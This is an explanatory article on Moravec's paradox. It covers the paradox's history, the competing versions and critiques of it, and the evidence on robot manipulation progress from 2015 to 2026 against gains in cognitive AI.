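# Moravec's Paradox and Whether Robot Manipulation Is Catching Up with Cognitive AI

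## What did Moravec claim, and what would "catching up" mean?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people, such as playing chess, proved easier for machines than tasks easy for people, such as picking up a chess piece. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who described the pattern in the 1980s. AI researchers still use it to guess which work machines will take over first, and they usually guess desk work before manual work.

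In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, while a person moved the pieces for it. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, needed the same help. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an article from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, gives a newer example. Language models could by then solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but could not write down the answer with a pencil. Moravec had made a similar comparison in *The Universal Robot* (1991), which described two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players as long as somebody typed in the moves. He thought a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would be complex and unreliable.

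In the sentence people usually quote, from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and mobility. He does not mention hands in that sentence, though his chess and block-stacking examples involve them.

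Others made similar remarks. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, had tried to build a robot that played with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a short section of *The Society of Mind* (1986), he concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." Rodney Brooks, a roboticist also at MIT, complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and had left out things a four-year-old does effortlessly, like telling a coffee cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the idea in 1994, writing that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

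They were responding to earlier optimism about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. He had some basis for this, since a 1956 program had found proofs in mathematical logic that college students struggled with, and a 1961 program had solved college calculus problems. Minsky recalled in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that researchers saw early on that logical deduction would be easy to program. People who believed thinking was mostly logic expected the rest to follow soon. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely, and Moravec rated them well below a six-month-old child.

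Optimism persisted even after that. In The Harvard Crimson's *MIT Making Computers Smarter Than Humans* (1985), MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that within ten years people would be able to buy a home robot for the price of a car, and that it would clean the floor, make the beds and cook.

### One name, three claims

People now use Moravec's name for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them may do little for the others.

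The most modest claim describes machines in the 1980s. In 1991, Moravec estimated that the average computer was a million times ahead of people at arithmetic, about level with them in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem proving, and a million times behind them in perception and the control of movement. For perception, he started from an estimate that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match a human retina, and scaled this up to ten trillion for a whole brain. Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, keeps the retina figure but raises the brain figure to a hundred trillion, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The rough picture is harder to dispute, and because it describes machines as they were in 1988, what robots can do in 2026 doesn't affect whether it was true.

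A bolder claim concerns the order in which machines acquire human abilities. Moravec gave its best-known version in 1997, when he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are gradually flooding. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, which flood first, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks. Pinker applied the idea to jobs, predicting that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger of being replaced, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Thirty years after Pinker, Erdil (2024) made a similar prediction in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expecting the abstract parts of research, software engineering and much of senior management to be automated before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

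Moravec expected robots to come later, but not slowly. In 1991 he predicted that universal robots able to manipulate most objects would arrive between 2000 and 2010, followed by robots that learned from experience in the next decade, robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation in the 2020s, and robots that reasoned in the 2030s. The first of those dates was clearly too early. His hardware forecast was more accurate. In 1998 he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s, and Erdil estimates that one H100, a chip used to train and run AI models, has roughly the raw processing power of a brain. Even with that computing power available, robots do not have human dexterity.

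Moravec's original claim was largely about computing power. The blog post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* suggests that he probably meant that reasoning takes little computation and that perception and movement take an enormous amount, which is not quite how people use the term today.

Finally, Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. He argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but on abstract thought for perhaps a hundred thousand. Others accept the pattern but explain it differently. In *Uncommon Sense*, another section of *The Society of Mind*, Minsky attributed it to the variety of knowledge that everyday tasks require. The logic and calculus programs each contained no more than a hundred or so facts, most of them alike, whereas a child building a house of blocks has to know about shape, color, space,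 time, support and balance, and to keep track of what it is doing. Each kind of knowledge needs its own form of representation. Physical Intelligence blames missing data, since the web is full of text but has almost no record of how an arm moves when it scrubs a pan. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the pattern itself in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objecting that nobody has tested it.

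### How a robot picks something up

Manipulation means using a robot's arms, grippers or hands to change the position or state of physical objects, for example by lifting a knight from a crowded chessboard.

Manipulation begins with sensing. Cameras supply images, sensors in the joints measure how far each one has turned, and some robots also measure pressure at the fingertips. The robot must use these readings to work out where the knight stands, which way it faces and what is next to it. Minsky's group wrote programs to find the edges of blocks in a television image, and others to recognize the robot's own hand. When vision proved unreliable, they added programs that checked by touch whether a block was where it appeared to be.

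A program or neural network called the policy then turns what the robot senses into its next movement. The movement is usually small, perhaps a few millimeters of travel or a slight closing of the gripper, and the policy produces a new one many times a second.

A three-millimeter error is harmless while the hand is in the air, but once the fingers touch the piece, it may determine whether the robot lifts the knight, tips it over or knocks over a bishop too. Friction, weight and stiffness are hard to see in an image, so the robot often can learn them only by pushing the object. Some tasks involve contact almost throughout. Spreading peanut butter requires carefully controlling the force on a knife, and peeling an orange requires continually adjusting the force while tracking which parts still have skin.

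The remaining part is correction, which means checking what happened and repairing any mistakes. Suppose a job has ten steps and the robot gets each one right 95% of the time. Without correction, it completes the whole job in only about 60% of attempts (0.95^10). If it notices half its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those, with the same odds, it completes the job in about 77% of attempts.

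A chess program faces almost none of this. It receives the exact position, the rules fix what each move does, and the final result is unambiguous.

Researchers usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completed the task as defined, and some also measure partial progress. Physical Intelligence tested its robots on household challenges proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robots averaged a 52% success rate and 72% task progress. Both numbers describe the same attempts, so a reader who sees only the progress figure may overestimate how useful the robots are.

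### How policies learn

Engineers once wrote policies by hand, but now they mostly train them, most commonly by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the sensor readings and how the person moved the arm at each instant. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar readings. Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of data to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. This method is vulnerable to small slips, which can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered. Egocentric video, which people record from their own viewpoint while doing a task, is a cheaper source of examples, but it contains no robot commands, so researchers have to infer what the robot should do.

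A policy can also improve by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Moravec's 1991 essay gives the example of a kitchen robot that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff. Each collision lowers the weight on the action that led to it, and each good result raises the weight on the action that led to that result. Over time, the robot switches to its other hand. The method needs a way to tell good results from bad, such as a verifier, which automatically checks whether an attempt succeeded. It is trivial to verify checkmate but much harder to verify that a pan is clean.

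A robot practicing in simulation can hit a cabinet thousands of times without breaking anything. Moravec also expected robots to practice this way, but he recognized that a simulator must include much that no camera shows directly, such as the force needed to turn a faucet. A policy trained on incorrect physics may fail on the real faucet.

Cognitive AI here means AI doing tasks that can be completed wholly through a computer, such as mathematics, coding and office work. Generalist models do most of these tasks. They are large models that developers train mainly on text, images and code for general use, not specifically to control robots. Much recent work on robot manipulation also starts with a model that already encodes some knowledge of the world, and developers use such models to control robots in several ways. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a model for images and language that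 developers have further trained on robot data to output movements. A world-action model (WAM) builds on a model that predicts how a scene will change, and derives movements from the prediction. In an agentic manipulation policy, a generalist model commands the robot directly and revises its actions during the task.

For the household challenges, Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its VLA, that is, trained it a little further on examples of each task. It gave the same extra training to an ordinary vision-language model that had never learned from robot data. That model completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. The company was testing its own product, although an outsider chose the tasks. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that general knowledge from the web was not sufficient by itself.

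None of those attempts was zero-shot, because in each one the system had already had some training or practice on the task. Zero-shot attempts are the most demanding test of transfer, the ability to perform well with objects, places, tasks or robots absent from the training data.

### Three ways to catch up

Suppose somebody scores cognitive AI and robots each year on a common scale from 0 to 100, based on how much of their respective kinds of work they can do reliably. "Catching up" could then mean that the difference between the scores is shrinking, that robots are improving faster than cognitive AI, or that the lag, the number of years since cognitive AI had the score robots have now, is getting shorter.

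The invented figures below pull these apart. They assume steady progress between the years shown.

| Year | Cognitive AI | Robots | Difference | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 | unknown |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 15 | unknown |
| 8 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 8 |
| 12 | 80 | 30 | 50 | 6 |
| 16 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 7.5 |

Between years 8 and 12, robots fall further behind in points, as the difference widens from 30 to 50. But the lag shrinks from eight years to six, because robots reach 30 in year 12 and cognitive AI reached it in year 6. Which one improved faster also depends on the measure. Robots gained fewer points (20 against 40), but their score tripled while cognitive AI's doubled.

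After year 12, the conclusions reverse. Robots gain 15 points while cognitive AI gains 10, so the difference narrows, but the lag grows to seven and a half years.

Lag compares robots' current score with cognitive AI's past scores. If *C*(*t*) is the cognitive score in year *t* and *P*(*t*) is the physical one, the lag in year *t* is *t* − *s*, where *s* is the year in which *C*(*s*) equaled *P*(*t*). The lag shortens only when robots cover a stretch of the scale faster than cognitive AI once did. In the example, robots took four years to go from 30 to 45 and cognitive AI took two and a half, so the lag grew. Any later slowdown in cognitive AI near the top of the scale would not affect the lag, though it would greatly affect the other two measures.

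Another advantage of lag is that it stays the same when one part of the scale is stretched and another squeezed, as long as both scores are changed in the same way. Differences and growth rates do not. Lag is also measured in years, which is useful for planning automation. But it only describes the past. In year 16, the table shows how long ago cognitive AI scored 45, but not when robots will reach 90.

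Measuring a lag between robot manipulation and cognitive AI also requires a common scale, and no ready-made one exists. The physical and cognitive tasks being compared must match in both breadth and reliability. A robot that turns a sock inside-out after training on eight hours of sock data has not caught up with a generalist model that answers an unfamiliar legal question, even if the robot succeeds every time, because its task is narrower.

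## Is the paradox an established fact?

All of this assumes that the pattern Moravec described is real. Narayanan points out that AI pioneers, TED speakers and popular videos repeat it as fact even though nobody has tested it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) also presents it as fact, using complex mathematics, chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages as supporting examples.

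Researchers could test the popular version of the paradox by taking a sample of tasks, measuring how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting one against the other. If that version is right, the points should slope downward. But researchers would have to choose the tasks, and Narayanan thinks the apparent pattern comes from that choice. He sorts tasks into a two-by-two grid.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
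|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, identifying hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

According to Narayanan, AI researchers mostly ignore two of the four cells. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, and these attract no attention. Tasks that are hard for both get little serious work because there is almost no progress to report. He puts "NP-complete" problems in this group, because computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no fast general method exists for solving them.

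The AI community focuses on the mixed cells, which hold tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. Soccer is a good test for AI because people show that it can be done, and companies invest heavily in web search because it lets people do something they could not do alone. Anyone who looks only at those two cells will see a strong negative relationship between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for AI. Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on, and that it cannot be used to predict which problems AI will solve next.

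His examples are debatable. One commenter on AI as Normal Technology, which published the essay, objected that soccer is hard for most people to learn, while searching the web is easy but tedious. "Hard" can mean slow to learn, laborious or unpleasant, and a task may fall in a different cell depending on which of these one measures.

### How selection can reverse a correlation

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose most of 400 tasks are either easy for both people and AI or hard for both, and researchers lose interest in 150 of each kind.

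| | All tasks | Interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 160 | 10 |
| Hard for both | 160 | 10 |
| Easy for people, hard for AI | 40 | 40 |
| Hard for people, easy for AI | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **400** | **100** |

Phi is the usual measure of correlation between two yes-or-no properties, and runs from +1 (they always match) to −1 (they never do). Here half the tasks are easy for people and half are easy for AI, so phi is the share of tasks where the two properties match minus the share where they do not. It is (320 − 80) / 400, or +0.6, for all 400 tasks, and (20 − 80) / 100, or −0.6, for the 100 interesting ones.

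AI can easily do 80% of the tasks that people find easy in the full list but only 20% in the short list, even though the abilities of people and AI are the same in both. With these numbers, the correlation between what is easy for people and what is easy for AI turns negative once researchers ignore more than three-quarters of the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Narayanan says there are endless such tasks, so researchers could plausibly ignore that many.

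The calculation shows only that selection could produce the paradox even if the opposite were true, not that this happened. Finding out would require measuring both difficulties on a sample that nobody had chosen for its interest.

### What measurements exist

Several researchers have measured how hard tasks within one kind of cognitive work are for people and for AI, and they mostly found that tasks that are harder for people are also harder for AI. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the models' average success rate fell steadily as the time a person needed for a task rose, and human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate.

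*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest sample, with 6,648 tasks drawn from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what workers do in each occupation. Experienced workers judged whether answers from 41 language models were usable without edits, and they accepted 60%. The acceptance rate was only about 7 percentage points lower for tasks that took a person ten times as long. Longer tasks were therefore slightly harder for the models, which is the opposite of what the paradox would suggest.

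Mertens and colleagues also filtered their sample, keeping only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. This removed purely physical work and much else that AI cannot do. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest acceptance rate of any job family, at 69%, because the sample included the paperwork and troubleshooting but not the repairs.

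Tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on long computer tasks in ordinary software. Most of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours were also hard for agents (76%). But only 11% of those that would take a person less than half an hour were easy for agents, and 44% were hard, largely because the agent had to read the screen and interact with it continually. AI can also solve problems that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test built from Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people got right, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong.

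In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) gave 100 puzzles of five types to people and to three AI models. They measured difficulty by how long people took and how much reasoning text the models generated before answering. Within each type of puzzle, the two measures rose together, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72 depending on the model. When they pooled all 100 puzzles, the correlations were negative, between −0.51 and −0.32.

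The reversal came mainly from two types of problem. Arithmetic puzzles, in which the goal was to make 24 from four whole numbers, took people the longest but required the least reasoning from every model. Finding the shortest path through a maze required the most reasoning from the models but took people less time than average. Harder mazes still took people longer and required more reasoning from the models.

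This helps defenders of the paradox a little, since Moravec was comparing kinds of task, not easy and hard examples of one kind. But the negative correlation depends on only five kinds of puzzle, which the researchers picked. It might well have disappeared if they had left out arithmetic and mazes. Both metrics also measure effort on puzzles that people and models could reliably solve, so they can't show what either would fail at.

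None of these samples includes a robot handling an object. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, covered physical work, scoring more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks for how readily AI could automate them. The index rated management and science as highly exposed, and construction and maintenance as barely exposed. However, Schaal had language models score the tasks using theoretical criteria, one of which was the paradox itself. This criterion assumed that skills on which people differ little, such as movement and touch, are hard for AI. The results therefore cannot count as evidence for the paradox.

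As of December 2026, nobody appears to have taken a broad sample of tasks, including physical ones, and measured how hard each was for people and for machines. Even a random sample from O\*NET would not be entirely neutral, because O\*NET lists work that employers pay for. It therefore omits many tasks that everyone can do and all tasks that nobody can do.

### Computer vision and Newell's "myth"

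Narayanan also offers computer vision as a counterexample. People used to cite it as proof of the paradox, because a small child could recognize a cat effortlessly and computers could not. Then, around 2012, the accuracy of object recognition rose sharply thanks to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas behind it in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. They lacked the idea of running neural networks on graphics chips.

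Machines learned to recognize everyday objects more than a decade before they could solve gold-medal problems from the Mathematical Olympiad. At least one skill of early childhood therefore came well before a very difficult adult one, which counts against reading the paradox as a claim about the order in which machines acquire skills. It counts less against Moravec's own argument, which was largely about computing power. A breakthrough in object recognition that depended on faster chips is roughly what he would have predicted.

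Object recognition is also only one part of seeing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) contains questions that require looking over a picture repeatedly, such as counting its regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models from the first half of 2026 scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. Narayanan is right that the old examples from vision have disappeared, but new ones have replaced them.

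In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Newell (1983), who helped write the 1956 program that proved theorems in logic, used the word "myth" for the idea that higher reasoning is fairly easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are very hard to automate. He was describing a split in the field between 1955 and 1965. People sometimes cite him as an earlier critic of the paradox, but he was not answering Moravec, whose book came out five years after Newell's paper.

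That split separated researchers who wrote programs to play games, prove theorems and solve puzzles from engineers who built systems to recognize letters, speech and images. The first group kept the name "AI" and regarded recognition as intellectually shallow. According to Newell, the myth arose in response, and it treated recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving as a mere add-on.

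Newell offered no evidence that the myth was false, and he warned readers that he had taken sides in some of these disputes. His account does support one of Narayanan's points, that beliefs about what is hard for machines have long followed from what particular researchers were working on. It also shows that the idea was circulating some twenty years before it was named after Moravec.

### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

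Narayanan also disputes the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which in the 1970s planned how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, where a complete set of rules is available. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that reasoning well enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields, such as law or scientific research, was "still very much unsolved."

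That is no longer true of mathematics. By September 2026, AI had made breakthroughs on long-standing open problems, and Wang and colleagues judged the latest systems comparable to highly skilled human researchers. Finding a proof that has eluded mathematicians for decades is open-ended work. But as in chess, someone can check the result, which fits Narayanan's suggestion that AI reasons best where it can get accurate feedback.

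His statement holds up better for law. Legal tasks had the lowest acceptance rate of any job family in the O\*NET sample, at 49.8%. That average includes small and older models, and none newer than 2025, so the best current models probably do better. But the tasks were self-contained and mostly one to ten hours long, and producing a usable draft falls short of replacing a lawyer. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

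So by late 2026 "very much unsolved" was an overstatement, though "solved" would be one too. Progress on open-ended reasoning also weakens Narayanan's broader case. If AI could reason only in closed domains, it would make little sense to say that reasoning is easy for machines and movement is hard. Moravec's contrast becomes more plausible as AI does more open-ended work while robots still struggle with household objects.

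### A narrower claim

Some readers who replied to Narayanan thought he was attacking a claim Moravec never made. One wrote that the paradox was never meant to cover every task, only to express the irony that chess is trivial for computers while filling a dishwasher is hard. Another said it contrasts abstractions with physical reality. The state of a chessboard fits into 32 bytes, whereas no practical amount of data fully describes a flower.

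This narrower claim is that machines mastered many reasoning tasks while still failing at manipulation. It doesn't require a correlation across all tasks, so the selection effect doesn't undermine it. For example, the trouble Minsky's robot had with children's blocks was not a result of filtering a list of 400 tasks.

Selection also can't explain why robot projects with plenty of money and attention took so long. Waymo began testing self-driving cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared how quickly the length of tasks AI could handle was growing in different fields. It was doubling about every 3 months in competition mathematics, but only about every 20 months in Tesla's driving software. Driving is physical work that many engineers have tried to automate, although it isn't manipulation.

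Unequal effort may still account for part of the lag. According to *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*, robotics has fallen behind partly because the two fields "are not equally resourced." Even a well-funded robotics project can belong to a field with far less money and far fewer people than cognitive AI.

Some direct but weak evidence supports the narrower claim. In 2022 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, asked 12 computer scientists to rate AI and robots on 13 tasks from tests that certify workers. Kalamova reports in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* that they generally rated physical subtasks lower than those involving reasoning and language. On average, they were 35% confident that a machine could do a manicure and 19% confident that it could give a perm. These were opinions, and the experts complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous.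 People also have to train for these tests, so the ratings are weak evidence about skills that come easily to everyone.

The OECD later rated AI as of November 2024 at level 2 out of 5 in both problem solving and manipulation. These equal ratings aren't evidence against the narrower claim, because the OECD built the scales separately. Each runs from what AI achieved long ago in that field to full human ability, so a 2 on one scale need not mean the same as a 2 on another.

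*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast without robots. The study tested 230 models on 1,503 questions about images and videos, such as which cup hides a ball after the cups are shuffled. The models did worse on abilities that people acquire in infancy than on those that develop later, while people did well on both. This supports the perception part of Moravec's claim, but answering a question about a hidden ball is much easier than reaching under the cup and taking it.

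The narrower claim is easier to defend than the popular one because it gives no reason to expect that plumbing will resist automation for longer than law, or that robots will improve slowly from here. Narayanan calls that expectation "false comfort," since a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision did. Whether the narrower claim still holds in 2026 depends on how well robots can now handle objects.

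## What could robots handle in 2015, and what can they handle in 2026?

In 2015 Amazon held a contest to see whether a robot could do a warehouse picker's job. Each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 specified products out of a shelf with 12 compartments and put them in a container. All the products came from a list of 25 that the teams knew in advance. A team from the Technical University of Berlin beat 25 others by picking 10 of its 12, using an arm fitted with a suction cup and a vacuum cleaner. Engineers had programmed most of the robot's behavior by hand.

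*Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll et al., 2016) reports that the winning robot handled about 30 products an hour, with a 16% failure rate. A person doing a harder version of the job handled about 400 an hour and made almost no mistakes.

### From grasping to following instructions, 2015 to 2024

The same year, Pinto and Gupta (2015) at Carnegie Mellon tried to do without the hand-programming. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, they describe how a robot reached for objects on a table about 50,000 times over 700 hours, while a sensor in its gripper recorded whether it had caught anything. They trained a neural network on the results, and nobody had to demonstrate a grasp or label one as good or bad. The robot then picked up objects it had trained on in 73% of attempts and unfamiliar ones in 66%. But it only reached straight down, and it did nothing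 with the objects after lifting them.

Google took trial and error much further in *QT-Opt* (2018), for which Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues ran seven robot arms for about four months and collected 580,000 grasp attempts. In 700 test grasps on unfamiliar objects, the system succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for Google's previous method. It used its camera to adjust throughout each attempt, so it learned to push crowded objects apart before grasping one, and to try again when something slipped. A 96% success rate at lifting unfamiliar objects out of a bin would still be respectable today, but the policy only lifted objects and took no instructions about where to put them or what to do with them.

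RT-1, another Google system, did take instructions. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained it on 130,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by teleoperating 13 robots, mostly in office kitchens, over 17 months. In more than 3,000 trials, the robots carried out 97% of the instructions from training and 76% of new ones. The new instructions mostly paired a familiar action with a different familiar object, and the actions were simple, such as picking up a can, standing a bottle upright or opening a drawer.

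In 2023 the same group trained a vision and language model on RT-1's demonstrations to create RT-2, the first system called a vision-language-action model. Over about 6,000 trials, it succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for RT-1. When asked for an extinct animal, it could pick out the toy dinosaur using knowledge from the web, although no robot demonstration had covered extinction. RT-2 was better than RT-1 at choosing objects but no better at handling them because, as its developers acknowledged, it learned no new movements from the web.

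Robots got better at handling objects as developers trained them on more varied robot data. By late 2024, Physical Intelligence had trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) called π0 on about 10,000 hours of such data. With further training on each task, π0 could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These tasks need two arms and involve materials that change shape. But developers tested π0 and its contemporaries in places that closely matched the training data, as Physical Intelligence acknowledged in *π0.5* (2025).

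### New homes, new tasks and new robots

The next model, π0.5, was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence tested it on two-armed, wheeled robots in such homes, telling them to put dishes in the sink, make the bed or clear the bedroom floor. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from robots of this type. The rest came from stationary robots in many other homes, different robots in laboratories, images and text on the web, and people talking a robot through a job one step at a time.

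Once the training data covered about 100 places, π0.5 did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. In a separate test, the robot had to move particular objects into a drawer, including kinds of object absent from its robot data. It succeeded with 94% of these. The success rate was 74% for a version trained without the web data and 31% for one trained without the data from stationary robots in other homes.

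Physical Intelligence calculated these rates over subtasks, such as putting one object in its proper place. A job of six such steps would succeed less often, about 69% of the time if the steps were independent. The company stressed that π0.5 was not designed to learn new skills or to be especially dexterous, and acknowledged that it did not always succeed on its first try.

Physical Intelligence turned to dexterity in December 2025, testing its robots on household challenges from a "Robot Olympics" that Benjie Holson had set out in a blog post, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five events. The robots averaged a 52% success rate. They completed the gold tasks in three events by going through a self-closing door with a lever handle, using a key, and washing a greasy pan. In the other two, they completed the silver tasks, turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog mess with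 a bag. Most tasks took under nine hours of new data.

The robot's hardware prevented it from winning the other two gold medals. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules didn't allow.

Holson had picked tasks that he expected to require better hardware. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he says that he "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. He thought that robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but robots without that ability learned both tasks from hundreds of demonstrations.

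A robot that succeeds with one key may not be able to use keys in general. In *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment for the research organization Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that the robot turned the key the right way up without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. The company showed no attempts on other locks, and the robot was about five times slower than a person.

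In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released π0.7, which needed much less training for each new job. The company's earlier models had performed best only after specializing in a task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model without this specialization matched the specialized models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at folding the harder laundry and building boxes.

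The improvement came partly from training on bad examples. Physical Intelligence had many recordings of robots working slowly or making mistakes, including from its own tests of older models. Training on them indiscriminately can make a model worse, because it learns to imitate the mistakes. For π0.7, the company labeled recordings by speed, quality and whether the robot had made an error. The model could then learn from all of them, and the operator could ask for fast work of the highest quality with no errors. A second model can also give the robot generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

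This allowed π0.7 to fold shirts with a robot for which no folding data existed. Most of the folding data came from a pair of light arms. The test used two UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier, and which the company's staff found harder to steer. π0.7 folded a T-shirt in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better, whereas the operators in its training data usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table.

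Ai and colleagues also had ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators try the task. They had an average of 375 hours of practice but had never folded a shirt with these arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, almost exactly the same rate as the policy, and made slightly more progress on average (90.9% against 85.6%). This is a fair test of transfer, since neither the people nor the policy had done the task on that robot. It is weak evidence about human dexterity, because the operators were working through a clumsy machine and would presumably have folded nearly every shirt with their own hands.

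π0.7 could also do some short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones. Longer ones were still beyond it without help. When the company asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained a planning model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job alone about as well as with a coach. No one had to steer its arms to teach it.

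The training datasets are so large that even the developers can't say for certain that such a task is unseen. Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.7* (2026) that its staff, after a long search, found two training recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material in a public dataset. These looked quite different from the test, so the robot did more than replay them.

According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60% to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. RT-1 showed a similar drop in 2022, from 97% on trained tasks to 76% on new ones. The rates have hardly changed in four years, but the tasks have become far harder, from picking up cans to folding shirts.

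### Hands, grippers and a car factory

Physical Intelligence's robots all have grippers with two parallel jaws. Google DeepMind has also been trying to control five-fingered hands. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that could control a humanoid robot's entire body, where earlier versions had controlled only the upper half. When told to put a watering can in the green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it to the shelves and put it in the bin. A second model planned the steps of longer jobs and kept track of progress.

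The results for five-fingered hands were mixed. Using a hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), the humanoid unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. It tied a trash bag in 44%, sealed a ziplock bag in 40% and used a dustpan in 32%. These rates come from Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2*, a summary by a company that sells tools for labeling data. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* gives the same rates for unscrewing the bulb and for both bags.

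Two-fingered grippers on a pair of fixed arms did better, with 74.2% for general picking and placing, 78.9% for sorting tools into kits and 89.6% for precise insertion. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* concludes that the more complicated hand made fine work worse, but the results don't show this because the hands and the grippers did different tasks. A gripper might have tied even fewer trash bags. eesel AI's explanation of the light bulb is more convincing. Screwing a bulb in is harder than unscrewing it because the robot has to keep the bulb aligned with the socket while turning it.

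The humanoid also had trouble with balance. With a different pair of hands, it picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts and from a table in 68.4%, but from the floor in only 45.7%. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at DeepMind, told reporters that true dexterity was still far off and that robots learn much less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

DeepMind did make it easier to move a policy to another robot. Google DeepMind (2026) tested a smaller version of the model, which runs on the robot's own computer, on two unfamiliar robots. With the largest amount of new training data tested, it succeeded 53.3% of the time on a small arm called the SO101 and 75.6% of the time on a two-armed robot from Dexmate. The previous version's success rates were 6.7% and 33.3% with the same amount of data. Unlike π0.7's shirt folding, these transfers required some examples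 from the new robot.

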